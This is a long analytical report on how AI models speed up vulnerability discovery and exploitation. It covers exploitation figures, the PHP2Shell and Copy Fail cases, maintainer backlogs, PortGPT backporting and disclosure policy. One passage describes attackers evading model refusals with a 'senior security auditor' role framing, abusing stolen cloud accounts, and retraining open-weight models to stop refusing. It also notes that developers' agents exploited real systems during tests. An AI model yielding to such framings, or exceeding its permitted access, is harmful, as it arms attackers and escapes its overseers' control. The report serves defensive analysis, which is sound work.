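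More often, attackers automate only part of a break-in. Many use open-source frameworks that coordinate several agents to scan a target, exploit simple flaws and adjust to the results. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, against banks, government bodies, hospitals and other organisations since at least August. Help Net Security reports that these frameworks leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

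None of these accounts mentions a search for missing backports, but attackers could benefit from missing backports without looking for them. An exploit built from an upstream fix may also work on any downstream copy that lacks the fix, if the code is similar enough.

### What the exploitation figures show

Google published a broader study on 30 September, covering January 2025 to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

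| Average per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 |
| N-days among them, by subtraction | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| Those that Google rates High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Google attributes most of the growth to N-days. In TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have a model analyse patches than to search for new flaws. The averages support the claim about N-days, which more than doubled and account for roughly 60% of the increase, but they don't show that AI caused the growth.

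The rise in zero-days depends heavily on one month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives 22 for August, about a quarter of the eight-month total. Without August, the monthly average is between nine and ten, not much above the 2025 average. 2025 was an ordinary year, with 90 exploited zero-days counted by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, within the range of 60 to 100 that Google had seen over the previous four years.

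The trend has several other possible explanations. With twice as many disclosures, attackers have more published flaws to choose from, even if they work no faster. The numbers are also small, and in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Google warns that vendors' disclosure schedules and bursts of activity by attackers can easily shift a monthly count. Better detection would also raise the count.

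The disclosure figures are even harder to interpret, because automated CVE assignment can inflate them. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* cites Google's example of the Linux kernel, which had about 5,000 CVEs, none of which Google had seen attackers exploit as a zero-day. Across all software, attackers exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

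Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the rise in zero-days may be small because models aren't yet good enough to find many important ones, or because attackers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second explanation is less likely, given how many researchers are looking. It's also possible that the best models can find such flaws, but most attackers either can't use those models or don't need to because they can still break in through known flaws. That explanation fits the lab results better than the other two.

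### How soon after a fix do attacks begin?

The most dramatic figure is a fall in the time to exploit from 63 days to below zero in seven years. It comes second-hand from Zafran, a security vendor, which cites a 2026 report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. A result below zero means attackers typically struck before the fix came out, so the measure must include zero-days. A larger share of zero-days could lower it even if nobody had become faster at turning fixes into exploits. Much of the fall also probably came before models could write useful exploits.

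Individual cases are more informative. In August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management servers. Once the flaws became public, researchers and the security firm Huntress used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign hit hundreds of organisations. According to Riley, the monitoring firm GreyNoise believes those attackers used language models to build their exploits. They went from one compromised machine to control of the victim's whole network within minutes.

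Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) adds that the same attackers used AI to test the exploits and pick targets. Four days is fast compared with Mandiant's 2020 sample, in which most N-days took a month or more. But PaperCut had already attracted attackers, and Google is more likely to describe fast attacks than slow ones.

A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows that AI can speed up attacks even if the attackers don't use it. An AI agent built by Hacktron, the firm behind the Discord experiment, found the flaw. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. The published accounts don't indicate that any of these groups used AI.

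### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by around 70% of websites, caused a much larger public emergency. CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 are memory errors that could let a remote attacker run code on a web server without a password. They affect PHP versions going back more than ten years.

Researchers at Calif were the first to find the two PHP flaws known together as PHP2Shell, according to a WIRED report cited in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. They had working exploits in early August, built with both AI and human expertise. OpenAI says that a researcher identified one flaw with its model GPT-5.6 Sol and that the security firm Wiz independently discovered both, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini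 4 Argon.

PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't considered it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Some of the weaknesses seemed too complex to exploit. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". If that is right, the models' most important contribution was to turn a known weakness into a working attack.

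PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October, but attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, recorded thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the public announcement. Amazon's decoy systems also caught some, and the company said it didn't know how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and millions by the next day.

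Most of these attempts probably failed. An attacker needs to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server to take full control. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of supposed exploits posted online didn't work, and defenders had to check each one. By 24 October, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, still hadn't seen a successful attack. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* later reported the first confirmed success, on a decoy server run by the researcher Adel Karimi. Another expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed his finding.

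The best-documented harm came from organisations taking systems offline as a precaution. The US National Security Agency advised organisations to do this with vulnerable systems they couldn't patch promptly, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). The UK's cybersecurity minister told parliament that the country had taken 32 government services offline, largely while staff installed updates. The Geek's *ИИ нашёл критические уязвимости в PHP* reports similar restrictions at government bodies in Finland and the Netherlands and at some European universities. LBC's *AI uncovers Linux bug leaving millions of devices ‘critically vulnerable’ to hackers* reports that hundreds of major websites shut down.

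Tom's Hardware also reports that 73% of PHP installations online were running versions that the project no longer supports. Because the October update didn't cover those versions, site owners had to move to a newer one or rely on somebody else, such as a Linux distribution, to backport the fix.

### Who gains more?

Defenders have an advantage because they can search first. A software maker can run a model on its own code before release, and once it fixes a flaw for everyone, no attacker can use it. According to ITPro, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has patched them all. On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". In the PHP case, early discovery let Cloudflare protect its customers, including those on its free plan, about nine hours before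 the announcement.

The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to update all of them. A company that patches 99% of its 1,000 servers on the first day still has ten unpatched. Models make this worse by reducing the work needed to try every recent flaw on every server.

An attacker who finds a vulnerable machine may still have to reach the faulty code and get from there to something valuable without being detected. Automated attacks currently generate a lot of visible activity, so an organisation that monitors its network has a fair chance of noticing them. Google expects them to become harder to detect.

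Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different flaws. Searching first works well for unknown flaws in a product like Firefox, whose maker can send updates directly to its users. It helps much less during the patch gap. More searching by defenders also gives attackers more fixes to study, and those fixes can be valuable to them. Google found that half of the flaws it attributes to AI discovery allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. It thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at the most sensitive code.

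Missing backports favour attackers even more, because the explanation of the flaw is public and no update is on the way. But downstream maintainers can use the same models to compare their code with upstream, and applying a missing fix is less work than building an exploit, because they don't first have to prove that the flaw is exploitable.

### Doubts about the Mythos claims

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie argued that outsiders can't tell how representative the model's published successes are. Their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, calls the results "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They accept that the model may be a real advance and that Anthropic seems to be acting responsibly.

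The most important question Schneier and Lie raise is how often Anthropic's model wrongly reports a flaw. Anthropic reported that human reviewers mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings, but that agreement doesn't show how many false reports were in its unfiltered output. Schneier and Lie note that researchers have seen similar models catch nearly every real bug while also reporting plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. Skilled people would still have to sort the results of a model like that.

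OpenAI's October run gives a partial answer. Its agents reproduced about three-quarters of the flaws they had reported, so at least one recent system doesn't overwhelm its users with false alarms. But this doesn't fill the gap in Anthropic's April results, because OpenAI tested a different model on code that its agents had selected, and published the figures itself.

The essay also questions whether Mythos Preview is unique, because the security firm Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. It doesn't explain how much of the search those models had to do themselves, and the amount of searching made a big difference in Heelan's experiment with o3. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a cheap model could have found the same flaws on its own. Aisle's result is more worrying for missing backports, because the published fix narrows the search.

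Schneier and Lie expect the model to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. They still worry about these systems, because an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the expertise the model lacks.

Other experts pointed to the lack of visible damage. In a review of the second quarter of 2026, Cisco Talos (2026) described an "artificial buffer zone" in which real-world impact hadn't caught up with what models could find. It counted close to 200 CVEs a day by the end of June, 49% more than a year before, but the author was still waiting for a sudden jump. Google's August figure works out to about 346 a day, so the jump in disclosures may have come soon afterwards. Attackers exploited 0.23% of those CVEs, which suggests that the buffer zone hasn't entirely gone.

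### What restricted access can delay

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, mostly large technology companies. The Next Web reports that Anthropic later expanded access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Early access gives the makers of widely used software time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. It helps less with products whose makers don't have access, which is why Schneier and Lie want access for academics and specialists in areas such as medical devices.

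Refusals by public models also delay attackers. OpenAI's filters worked well in the ExploitGym tests, but attackers keep looking for ways around such limits. Some told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor to make their requests look like legitimate research. Others break into companies' cloud accounts to use the victims' AI services. In the worst cases, this ran up $1 million in charges. The models can still refuse requests from a stolen account, but the attackers avoid the cost, which Google considers one of the main barriers for them.

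Restricting outsiders also doesn't cover every danger, since developers' own agents have exploited flaws on real systems during tests.

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so providers can't restrict access or close accounts, and users can retrain the models to stop refusing. The operator of exploit_agent was already using locally hosted models alongside commercial ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that estimate holds for exploit writing, open-weight models would have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The hardest exploits may take longer, because the estimate covers cyber tasks in general.

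Some companies also try to shorten the lag by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Next Web argues that the US slows the spread of defensive tools to allies if it restricts access, but speeds up copying by rivals if it opens access.

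A delay of four to seven months is useful if people use it to install fixes. Mozilla can find a flaw, repair it and update most Firefox users well within that time. The Android fixes that Shehada and Qian followed took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones, which would take up most or all of the delay. If a copy of the software is missing a backported fix, the delay doesn't help unless somebody notices that the fix is missing.

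## Can fixes reach users as fast as flaws are found?

In open-source software, models currently find flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. After a model reports a flaw, people have to check the report, write a fix, release it, apply it to other copies of the code and install it. Models can help with several of these steps, but so far they have sped up finding flaws far more.

### What Anthropic's counts include

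Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects. On 2 November 2026 it listed 37,966 candidates, 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers and 629 that maintainers were known to have patched upstream. Reports reach maintainers by two routes, so these totals are not successive stages for a single group of flaws.

Some candidates go to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one and write a report if it is real. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. Only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers this way, and Anthropic says that limited capacity is holding up many other confirmed bugs. Anthropic sent the remaining 3,225 reports to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. These make up 63% of the total and may include false positives.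 So the 5,087 reported flaws are not a subset of the 6,009 valid ones, and the totals don't show how many of the 629 patches came from each route.

"Valid" means an outside firm considered the bug real. The count includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms can also be wrong. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the 94.2% may not hold for the 31,590 candidates the firms haven't reviewed.

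Some valid findings are also less serious than first rated. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, as high or critical.

The same article gives Anthropic's totals for 22 May, which makes it possible to estimate the pace.

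| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Judged valid by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch upstream | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November and maintainers had kept patching at the same rate, they would have needed almost four years to clear the backlog.

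The backlog looks worse than it is, because many reports are recent and some describe bugs that nobody needs to fix. But at least 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May still had no known patch more than five months later. This minimum assumes that all 629 patches were for flaws reported by that date.

### What an upstream patch leaves undone

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. Each downstream copy also needs the fix, and some copies miss it for the reasons given in the first section. Some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory, which makes the fix easier to overlook.

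A flaw can be publicized before even the upstream project has released a fix. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a message that Joe Malcolm sent to a public security list on 20 February 2026. He had looked up the three flaws that Anthropic used as examples when it announced its first 500 finds. None appeared to have a CVE, and the fixes for two weren't yet in any release. He wondered whether the maintainers considered the flaws less important than Anthropic did.

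### The load on maintainers

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), says the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week around 2024. Over the next year that rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to "AI slop". Since the start of 2026, the list has received five to ten reports a day, more than ten times the original rate. Most of the new reports are correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

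Correct reports take more work than bad ones, because somebody has to fix the bug. But in the same comment on the news site LWN, Tarreau said he suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones. If so, kernel developers are working through a long backlog, and the reports should eventually slow down.

Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. Several people run similar tools on the same code, and they can't see what others have already sent to a private list. In May, Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Maintainers were spending their time telling people that somebody had fixed the bug weeks earlier. The kernel's rules now ask for a short report with a tested way to reproduce the flaw, and Torvalds urged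 people to write a patch too. In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*, he calls AI-found bugs "short-term pain" and estimates that the last two kernel releases had about 20% more commits than usual.

The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had more trouble with bad reports. They ended their bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, in January 2026. SRLabs recounts that they also moved their reporting to GitHub, then returned to the bounty platform HackerOne in February without restoring payments. They needed a system that let them discuss reports privately, ban people who abused it, and publish invalid reports clearly marked as such. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in many open-source projects, has been on hold since March and has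 cut its rewards by up to 75%.

Ending payments discourages people from submitting junk, but doesn't reduce the work that real flaws create. Cimpanu expects that sorting through reports may start to delay patches. Pressure from reports can also lead developers to make changes with little benefit. In OpenSC, a library for smart cards, a developer proposed replacing a standard text function and noted that the function attracts automated reports. Eli Schwartz, who pointed this out on the security list, thought the aim was to get fewer reports rather than to make the software safer.

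Projects with large paid teams cope much better. Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in one April release and Chrome fixed 1,072 in June, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

That article also shows that Torvalds's remark on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports was about BPF, one part of the kernel, although ITPro quoted it as if it applied to the whole kernel. BPF lets users load small programs into the kernel once it has checked that they are safe. Torvalds was passing on a claim by Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF. Torvalds thought that most other areas "haven't reached that point yet".

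Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out that the announcement contained no counts, so nobody can check the claim. It also suggests that BPF might be ahead because its developers had been using AI to review new changes for some time, which catches bugs before anyone has to report them, and because many BPF fixes come with a test that keeps the bug from returning. If this explanation is right, other parts of the kernel could catch up by doing the same.

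When upstream developers fix flaws faster, maintainers of older versions have more fixes to port. *Automated Patch Backporting in Linux (Experience Paper)* (2021) found that about 8% of mainline commits end up in older versions, often more than a month later. The kernel community has since cut its standard long-term support from six years to two because the work was too much, according to *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026). A company that promises its customers longer support has to port the later fixes itself or find someone else to do it.

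### How a model backports a fix

The best-documented tool for this work is PortGPT, which uses a language model to imitate how an experienced developer ports a patch. *PortGPT* (2025) illustrates this with a fix for CVE-2022-32250, a use-after-free in the kernel's packet filter. The fix moved a check earlier in the code, but it wouldn't apply to the 5.4 branch, and someone on the kernel's mailing list asked for a volunteer to port it.

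PortGPT splits a patch into blocks of changed lines and handles them one at a time. For each block, the model searches the history of that code since the two versions diverged. Here the model found that one variable had a different name in the older version. The function in the second block didn't exist in the older version, but the model traced its code to another file, where it had been before developers moved it.

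The model then rewrites each block to fit the older code and tries to apply it. If the surrounding lines don't match, the tool shows the model where they differ, and the model tries again. Once all the blocks apply, PortGPT combines them and compiles the program.

The compiler catches problems that the model missed. In one fix, the new code used a lock that the older version didn't have. After the compiler reported the error, the model looked up the data's definition in the older version, found a comment naming the lock that protected it, and used that lock instead. Without the compiling step, PortGPT's success rate on its hardest set of patches fell from 62% to 50%.

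If an input that triggers the flaw is available, PortGPT can run it on the patched program as a last step, along with the project's ordinary tests. On average, porting a patch took under three minutes and cost 19 cents in model fees.

Yang and colleagues later tested PortGPT and four other tools under the same rules. PortGPT performed best, and the success rates for easy and hard patches in the first section are its results.

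| Test of PortGPT | Correct ports |
|---|---|
| 1,815 older Linux kernel patches | 89.2% |
| 146 harder patches from 34 programs | 62.3% |
| 18 fixes that had failed to port to Linux 6.1 | 9 |
| 16 ports to Ubuntu kernels | 10 |
| Yang and colleagues' 634 recent patches | about 66% |
| Yang and colleagues' 45 patches tested by running the program | 36 |

The 89.2% looks better than it is, because about three-quarters of those patches needed no changes to the code or only had to go in a different place. The nine ports to Linux 6.1 are more impressive, because nobody had managed to port those fixes before, and the kernel's maintainers reviewed and accepted all nine. Nine other attempts failed. In seven of them, the structure of the code had changed too much. In the other two, the patch applied without any changes but then broke something.

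Larger patches are also harder to port. In Yang and colleagues' test, PortGPT ported 74% of patches that changed a single file and 26% of those that changed more than five. No tool ported a patch of more than 500 lines.

These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so comparing them with the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in 2026 can't show that attackers are ahead. A newer model may port fixes much better, although GPT-5 solved only one more of the 146 harder cases than GPT-4o did.

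### When a wrong backport looks right

Yang and colleagues also examined 120 failed attempts by the tools at the patches that needed renaming or restructuring.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The patch was malformed, in the wrong place, or missing the necessary edit | 45.0% |
| The tool made only some of the changes needed across several functions or files | 39.2% |
| The patch used functions or definitions that the older code lacks | 8.3% |
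| The patch compiled but relied on something that works differently in the older code | 6.7% |

Many of these errors are harmless because they are obvious. A malformed patch won't apply, and one that calls a missing function won't compile. Errors are dangerous when they still produce a working program, as a partial port can if the missing changes aren't needed for compiling. When PortGPT tried to port the first section's Linux change to GrapheneOS, it made two edits to definitions, one of them wrong, and left out all eight edits to the program's logic.

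*PortGPT* gives an example of a patch that compiles but doesn't fix the flaw. A program copies a user's text into a buffer without checking its length. The upstream fix limits the copy to 63 bytes and adds an end marker, which works for a 64-byte buffer, but the buffer in the older version holds only 32 bytes. A tool that only adjusts the names will produce a patch that applies and compiles, but an attacker can still write 32 bytes past the end of the buffer.

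This copy now looks safe. The change log lists the CVE as fixed, the package has a new version number, and scanners that rely on the vendor's records stop warning about it. A tool that searches the code for the upstream fix may find the new length limit and report "patched". A comparison with upstream can still reveal a missing backport, but after an incorrect backport, only an attacker trying the exploit has much reason to look again.

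The best protection against a faulty patch is to run the patched program on an input that triggers the flaw, as described in the second section, and then run the project's own tests. Reading the patch isn't always enough. In one of Yang and colleagues' 45 cases, PortGPT's patch matched the developers' own fix but failed when the researchers ran it. In another, the patch worked even though it didn't resemble the developers' fix closely enough to count as a match.

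But such inputs are often missing. Yang and colleagues could assemble a vulnerable build, a triggering input and a working test for only 45 of their 634 patches. Models could help, since an agent that can work out from a kernel fix how to cause a crash, as in *Patch-to-PoC*, can also give a maintainer the missing test. Passing that test wouldn't prove that the patch blocks every route to the flaw. The PortGPT researchers advise users to treat its output as a suggestion and review it by hand, which the 19 cents doesn't cover.

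Letting PortGPT see the test results helped only slightly. Yang and colleagues gave it up to four rounds to repair its failed patches, and the number of correct ports rose from 36 to 37.

OpenAI is more optimistic about automation. After its October kernel run, it called automated patch generation "essential" to keep up with the rate at which models find flaws, ITPro reports. But a machine-written patch for a new flaw needs the same review, and someone then has to port it to older versions.

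### What Ubuntu's maker says it does

Canonical aims to prepare, test and release its most important Ubuntu updates within 24 hours on average. It sets no such target for the rest, and prioritizes them by the likely risk to Ubuntu users instead of relying on standard severity scores.

Canonical also tries to reduce the delay after it releases a fix. Its Livepatch service repairs a running kernel in memory, so administrators don't have to schedule a restart. If no fix is ready, it tries to publish a workaround, such as a change of settings. Ubuntu also uses AppArmor, which restricts what each program may do. This can keep an attacker who has taken over one program from going further, but AppArmor is part of the kernel, so it offers little protection once an attacker controls the kernel.

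These measures are sensible, but the 24-hour figure is a goal for updates that Canonical selects, and the company doesn't report how often it meets that goal. In October 2026, Ubuntu still listed several versions as vulnerable or awaiting a fix two weeks after the CVE for Anthropic's remote Linux attack appeared.

Canonical offers up to 15 years of security maintenance through Ubuntu Pro. This protects customers who can't upgrade, but Canonical must also port fixes to code that may be more than a decade behind upstream, where automated tools do worst. Canonical says it is using AI agents to look for flaws in its own products, but doesn't mention using them to port fixes or check for missing ones.

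### Fifteen days of exposure, or 44

Suppose a fix becomes public, an attacker starts writing an exploit the same day, and the update reaches a machine 45 days later. If the exploit takes 30 days to write, the machine is exposed for 15 days, but if a model writes it in one day, the machine is exposed for 44.

In general, the exposure is the update delay minus the time needed to write the exploit, or zero if the update arrives first. The table shows the exposure for some other delays.

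| Update arrives after | Exposure if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposure if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | none | 6 days |
| 30 days | none | 29 days |
| 45 days | 15 days | 44 days |
| 181 days (the median for the Pixel fixes) | 151 days | 180 days |
| Never (a missing backport) | no end | no end |

Faster exploits make the biggest difference to people who install updates fairly quickly. A company that updates its machines every 30 days used to stay ahead of an exploit that took 30 days to write. Now that the exploit takes one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. A phone that waits 181 days for an update was already exposed for most of that time. Further exposure now depends almost entirely on how soon the update arrives, because cutting the work of writing an exploit from one day to one hour would add less than a day.

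Assuming a one-day exploit is realistic for some software. Cimpanu reports that the developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, patched a flaw on a Wednesday in May 2026, and attacks began that Friday. A site that waited 45 days to update would have been open to attack for 43 of them. Cimpanu doesn't say whether the attackers used AI.

Automated backporting could recover much of the lost time. If porting the fix takes 30 of the 45 days and releasing and installing it takes the other 15, a tool that ports the fix in a day would cut the total to 16. If an attacker can write an exploit in one day, users would then be exposed for 15 days, the same as before models sped up attackers. But an incorrect port leaves the machine exposed while its owner believes the update fixed the problem.

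The calculation covers one flaw, but people keep finding new ones, and models are adding to the number. Suppose ten fixes a year lead to exploits that would work on a particular machine. If the machine is exposed to each for 15 days, it is open to an average of 0.4 exploits at any time (10 × 15 ÷ 365). At 44 days each, the average is 1.2. If models also double the number of such fixes to 20 a year, the average rises to 2.4, about six times the original figure. Average exposure depends on the number of flaws multiplied by the delay, so finding more flaws makes the machine safer only if its updates also arrive sooner.

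## How should coordinated disclosure respond?

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publishing the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. The deadline, usually 90 days, gives maintainers time to work, and the prospect of publication gives them a reason not to ignore the report. AI models strain this arrangement because they let more people find the same flaw. Coordinated disclosure has never suited missing backports well, because the flaw is already public before anyone reports that the fix is missing.

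### What a 90-day deadline assumes

A 90-day deadline makes sense if few people can find the flaw, it stays secret in the meantime, and one maintainer can fix it for everybody.

Maintainers have begun to doubt that only a few people can find a given flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to the public mailing list oss-security, Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such reports. Three weeks later, in the same thread, Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) pointed to others who seemed to agree, including maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three DNS servers, which translate internet names into addresses.

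There is some evidence for this beyond maintainers' impressions. OpenAI reports that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, and that the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. OpenAI doesn't show that all five relied on that flaw, and other fixes may have broken some of the entries. But it would be odd for so many to withdraw if nobody else had found the flaw.

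The other two assumptions fail for a missing backport. The upstream fix has already made the flaw public. The upstream maintainers have already fixed their own code and usually can't change the downstream package, so a report has to reach the packager to get the flaw fixed there.

It may still be secret that this particular package lacks the fix, and perhaps that somebody has an exploit that works on it. Keeping that private for a short time is worthwhile, because attackers may not have checked the package. But they can check it easily, and the packager only has to port an existing fix, so 90 days is hard to justify.

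### The Copy Fail case

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic code that dates from 2017 and lets an ordinary user gain full control. The security firm Theori says on copy.fail, its website about the flaw, that its researcher Taeyang Lee had the original idea about where to look. Theori's AI tool then audited the whole cryptographic subsystem in about an hour. The resulting exploit worked reliably, without changes, on Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Amazon's distribution.

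Most of the dates below come from UCLA's *linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026), a warning to the university's staff. James (2026) supplied the public message of 27 March in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, and Solar Designer (2026) counted the scores of 25 April in *CVE-2026-31431*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team |
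| 27 March | A message on a public kernel mailing list mentioned part of the flaw's effect |
| 1 April | Kernel developers put the fix into the mainline |
| 22 April | The kernel's CVE team assigned a number |
| 25 April | The CVE team scored the flaw 7.8 out of 10, along with 167 others that day |
| 29 April | Theori published the flaw and a working exploit |
| 30 April | A threat-monitoring service reported attacks |

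The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May.

The CopyFail exploit appears to have come out before the distributions were ready. Debian released its update on the evening of 30 April, a day after the exploit. In *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, Wilson (2026) interviewed two people from Theori about why this happened, and he concedes in his summary that "mistakes were made". Theori had claimed on its website that it held the exploit back for a month "while distros prepared patches" and that the major updates were out. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* also reported that the affected distributions had issued patches first.

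For most of April, Copy Fail was itself a case of a missing backport. The fix had been public for 28 days when Theori published the exploit, but the people who needed to backport it didn't know it was urgent.

Theori says it misunderstood the process. James quotes Brian Pak of Theori as saying that the firm gave the kernel's security team a fully working exploit and only later learned that such details don't automatically reach distributions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Theori published the exploit so that defenders could check their systems and test their vendors' patches. The misunderstanding is believable, but Theori had tested its exploit on four distributions and could have checked whether each had an update before announcing that they had one.

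The kernel developers think they did their job. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who writes in the same thread as Greg KH (2026), explained that the security team's role ends once a fix is in the mainline and that the team makes no announcements to anyone. In a later message, he added that a separate group of volunteers assigns CVE numbers, usually about a month after a fix reaches a public release. In response to a complaint that the process seemed hostile, he asked whether it was hostile to distributions "that do not follow the stable kernel releases".

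A distribution that takes every stable release gets fixes without having to know which ones matter. That wouldn't have been enough here, because Debian's kernel follows the 6.12 long-term branch, which didn't include the fix until 30 April.

People who work on distributions thought the kernel developers had withheld a warning they could easily have given. James, who works on the Gentoo distribution, pointed out that the developers had known about the impact from the start and asked whether they were "honestly proud of how this went". Kroah-Hartman had said he was surprised that people overlooked a CVE with a score, since the kernel team scores few of them. Solar Designer, who speaks for a private mailing list called linux-distros, checked whether the score could have alerted a distribution. The CVE scored 7.8, which didn't stand out because the other 167 scores from that day ranged from 7.1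 to 9.8.

The CVE's description wouldn't have helped either. The CVE team copies the commit message, which in this case described removing some complicated code and didn't mention an attack. Shepherd (2026), also in that thread, wrote that the description "tells a user nothing". She was frustrated with Theori too, but thought a process this opaque was bound to produce such a case.

The distributions have the stronger argument, though both sides have a point. The kernel team can't analyse every fix for exploitability, but it didn't need to here because Theori had sent it a working exploit. Either party could have prevented most of the trouble by sending one email.

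### What the current rules require

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a default deadline of 90 days, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or workaround within seven days. Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that downstream users have time to install it. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 30 days, Anthropic tries to involve an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline expires.

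Anthropic also promises to label reports that began with AI, include a candidate patch where it can, and try to agree on a pace before sending a project many findings. It says a human researcher "generally" reviews and confirms each finding first. That qualification matters because no outside firm had checked well over half of the reports it had sent by November.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme lets maintainers decide how to handle disclosure. Its security engineers consult each project before looking for flaws, review every finding by hand and help to write patches and tests. This is considerate, but the announcement sets no deadline for disclosure, so a flaw could apparently stay secret for a long time if a maintainer does nothing.

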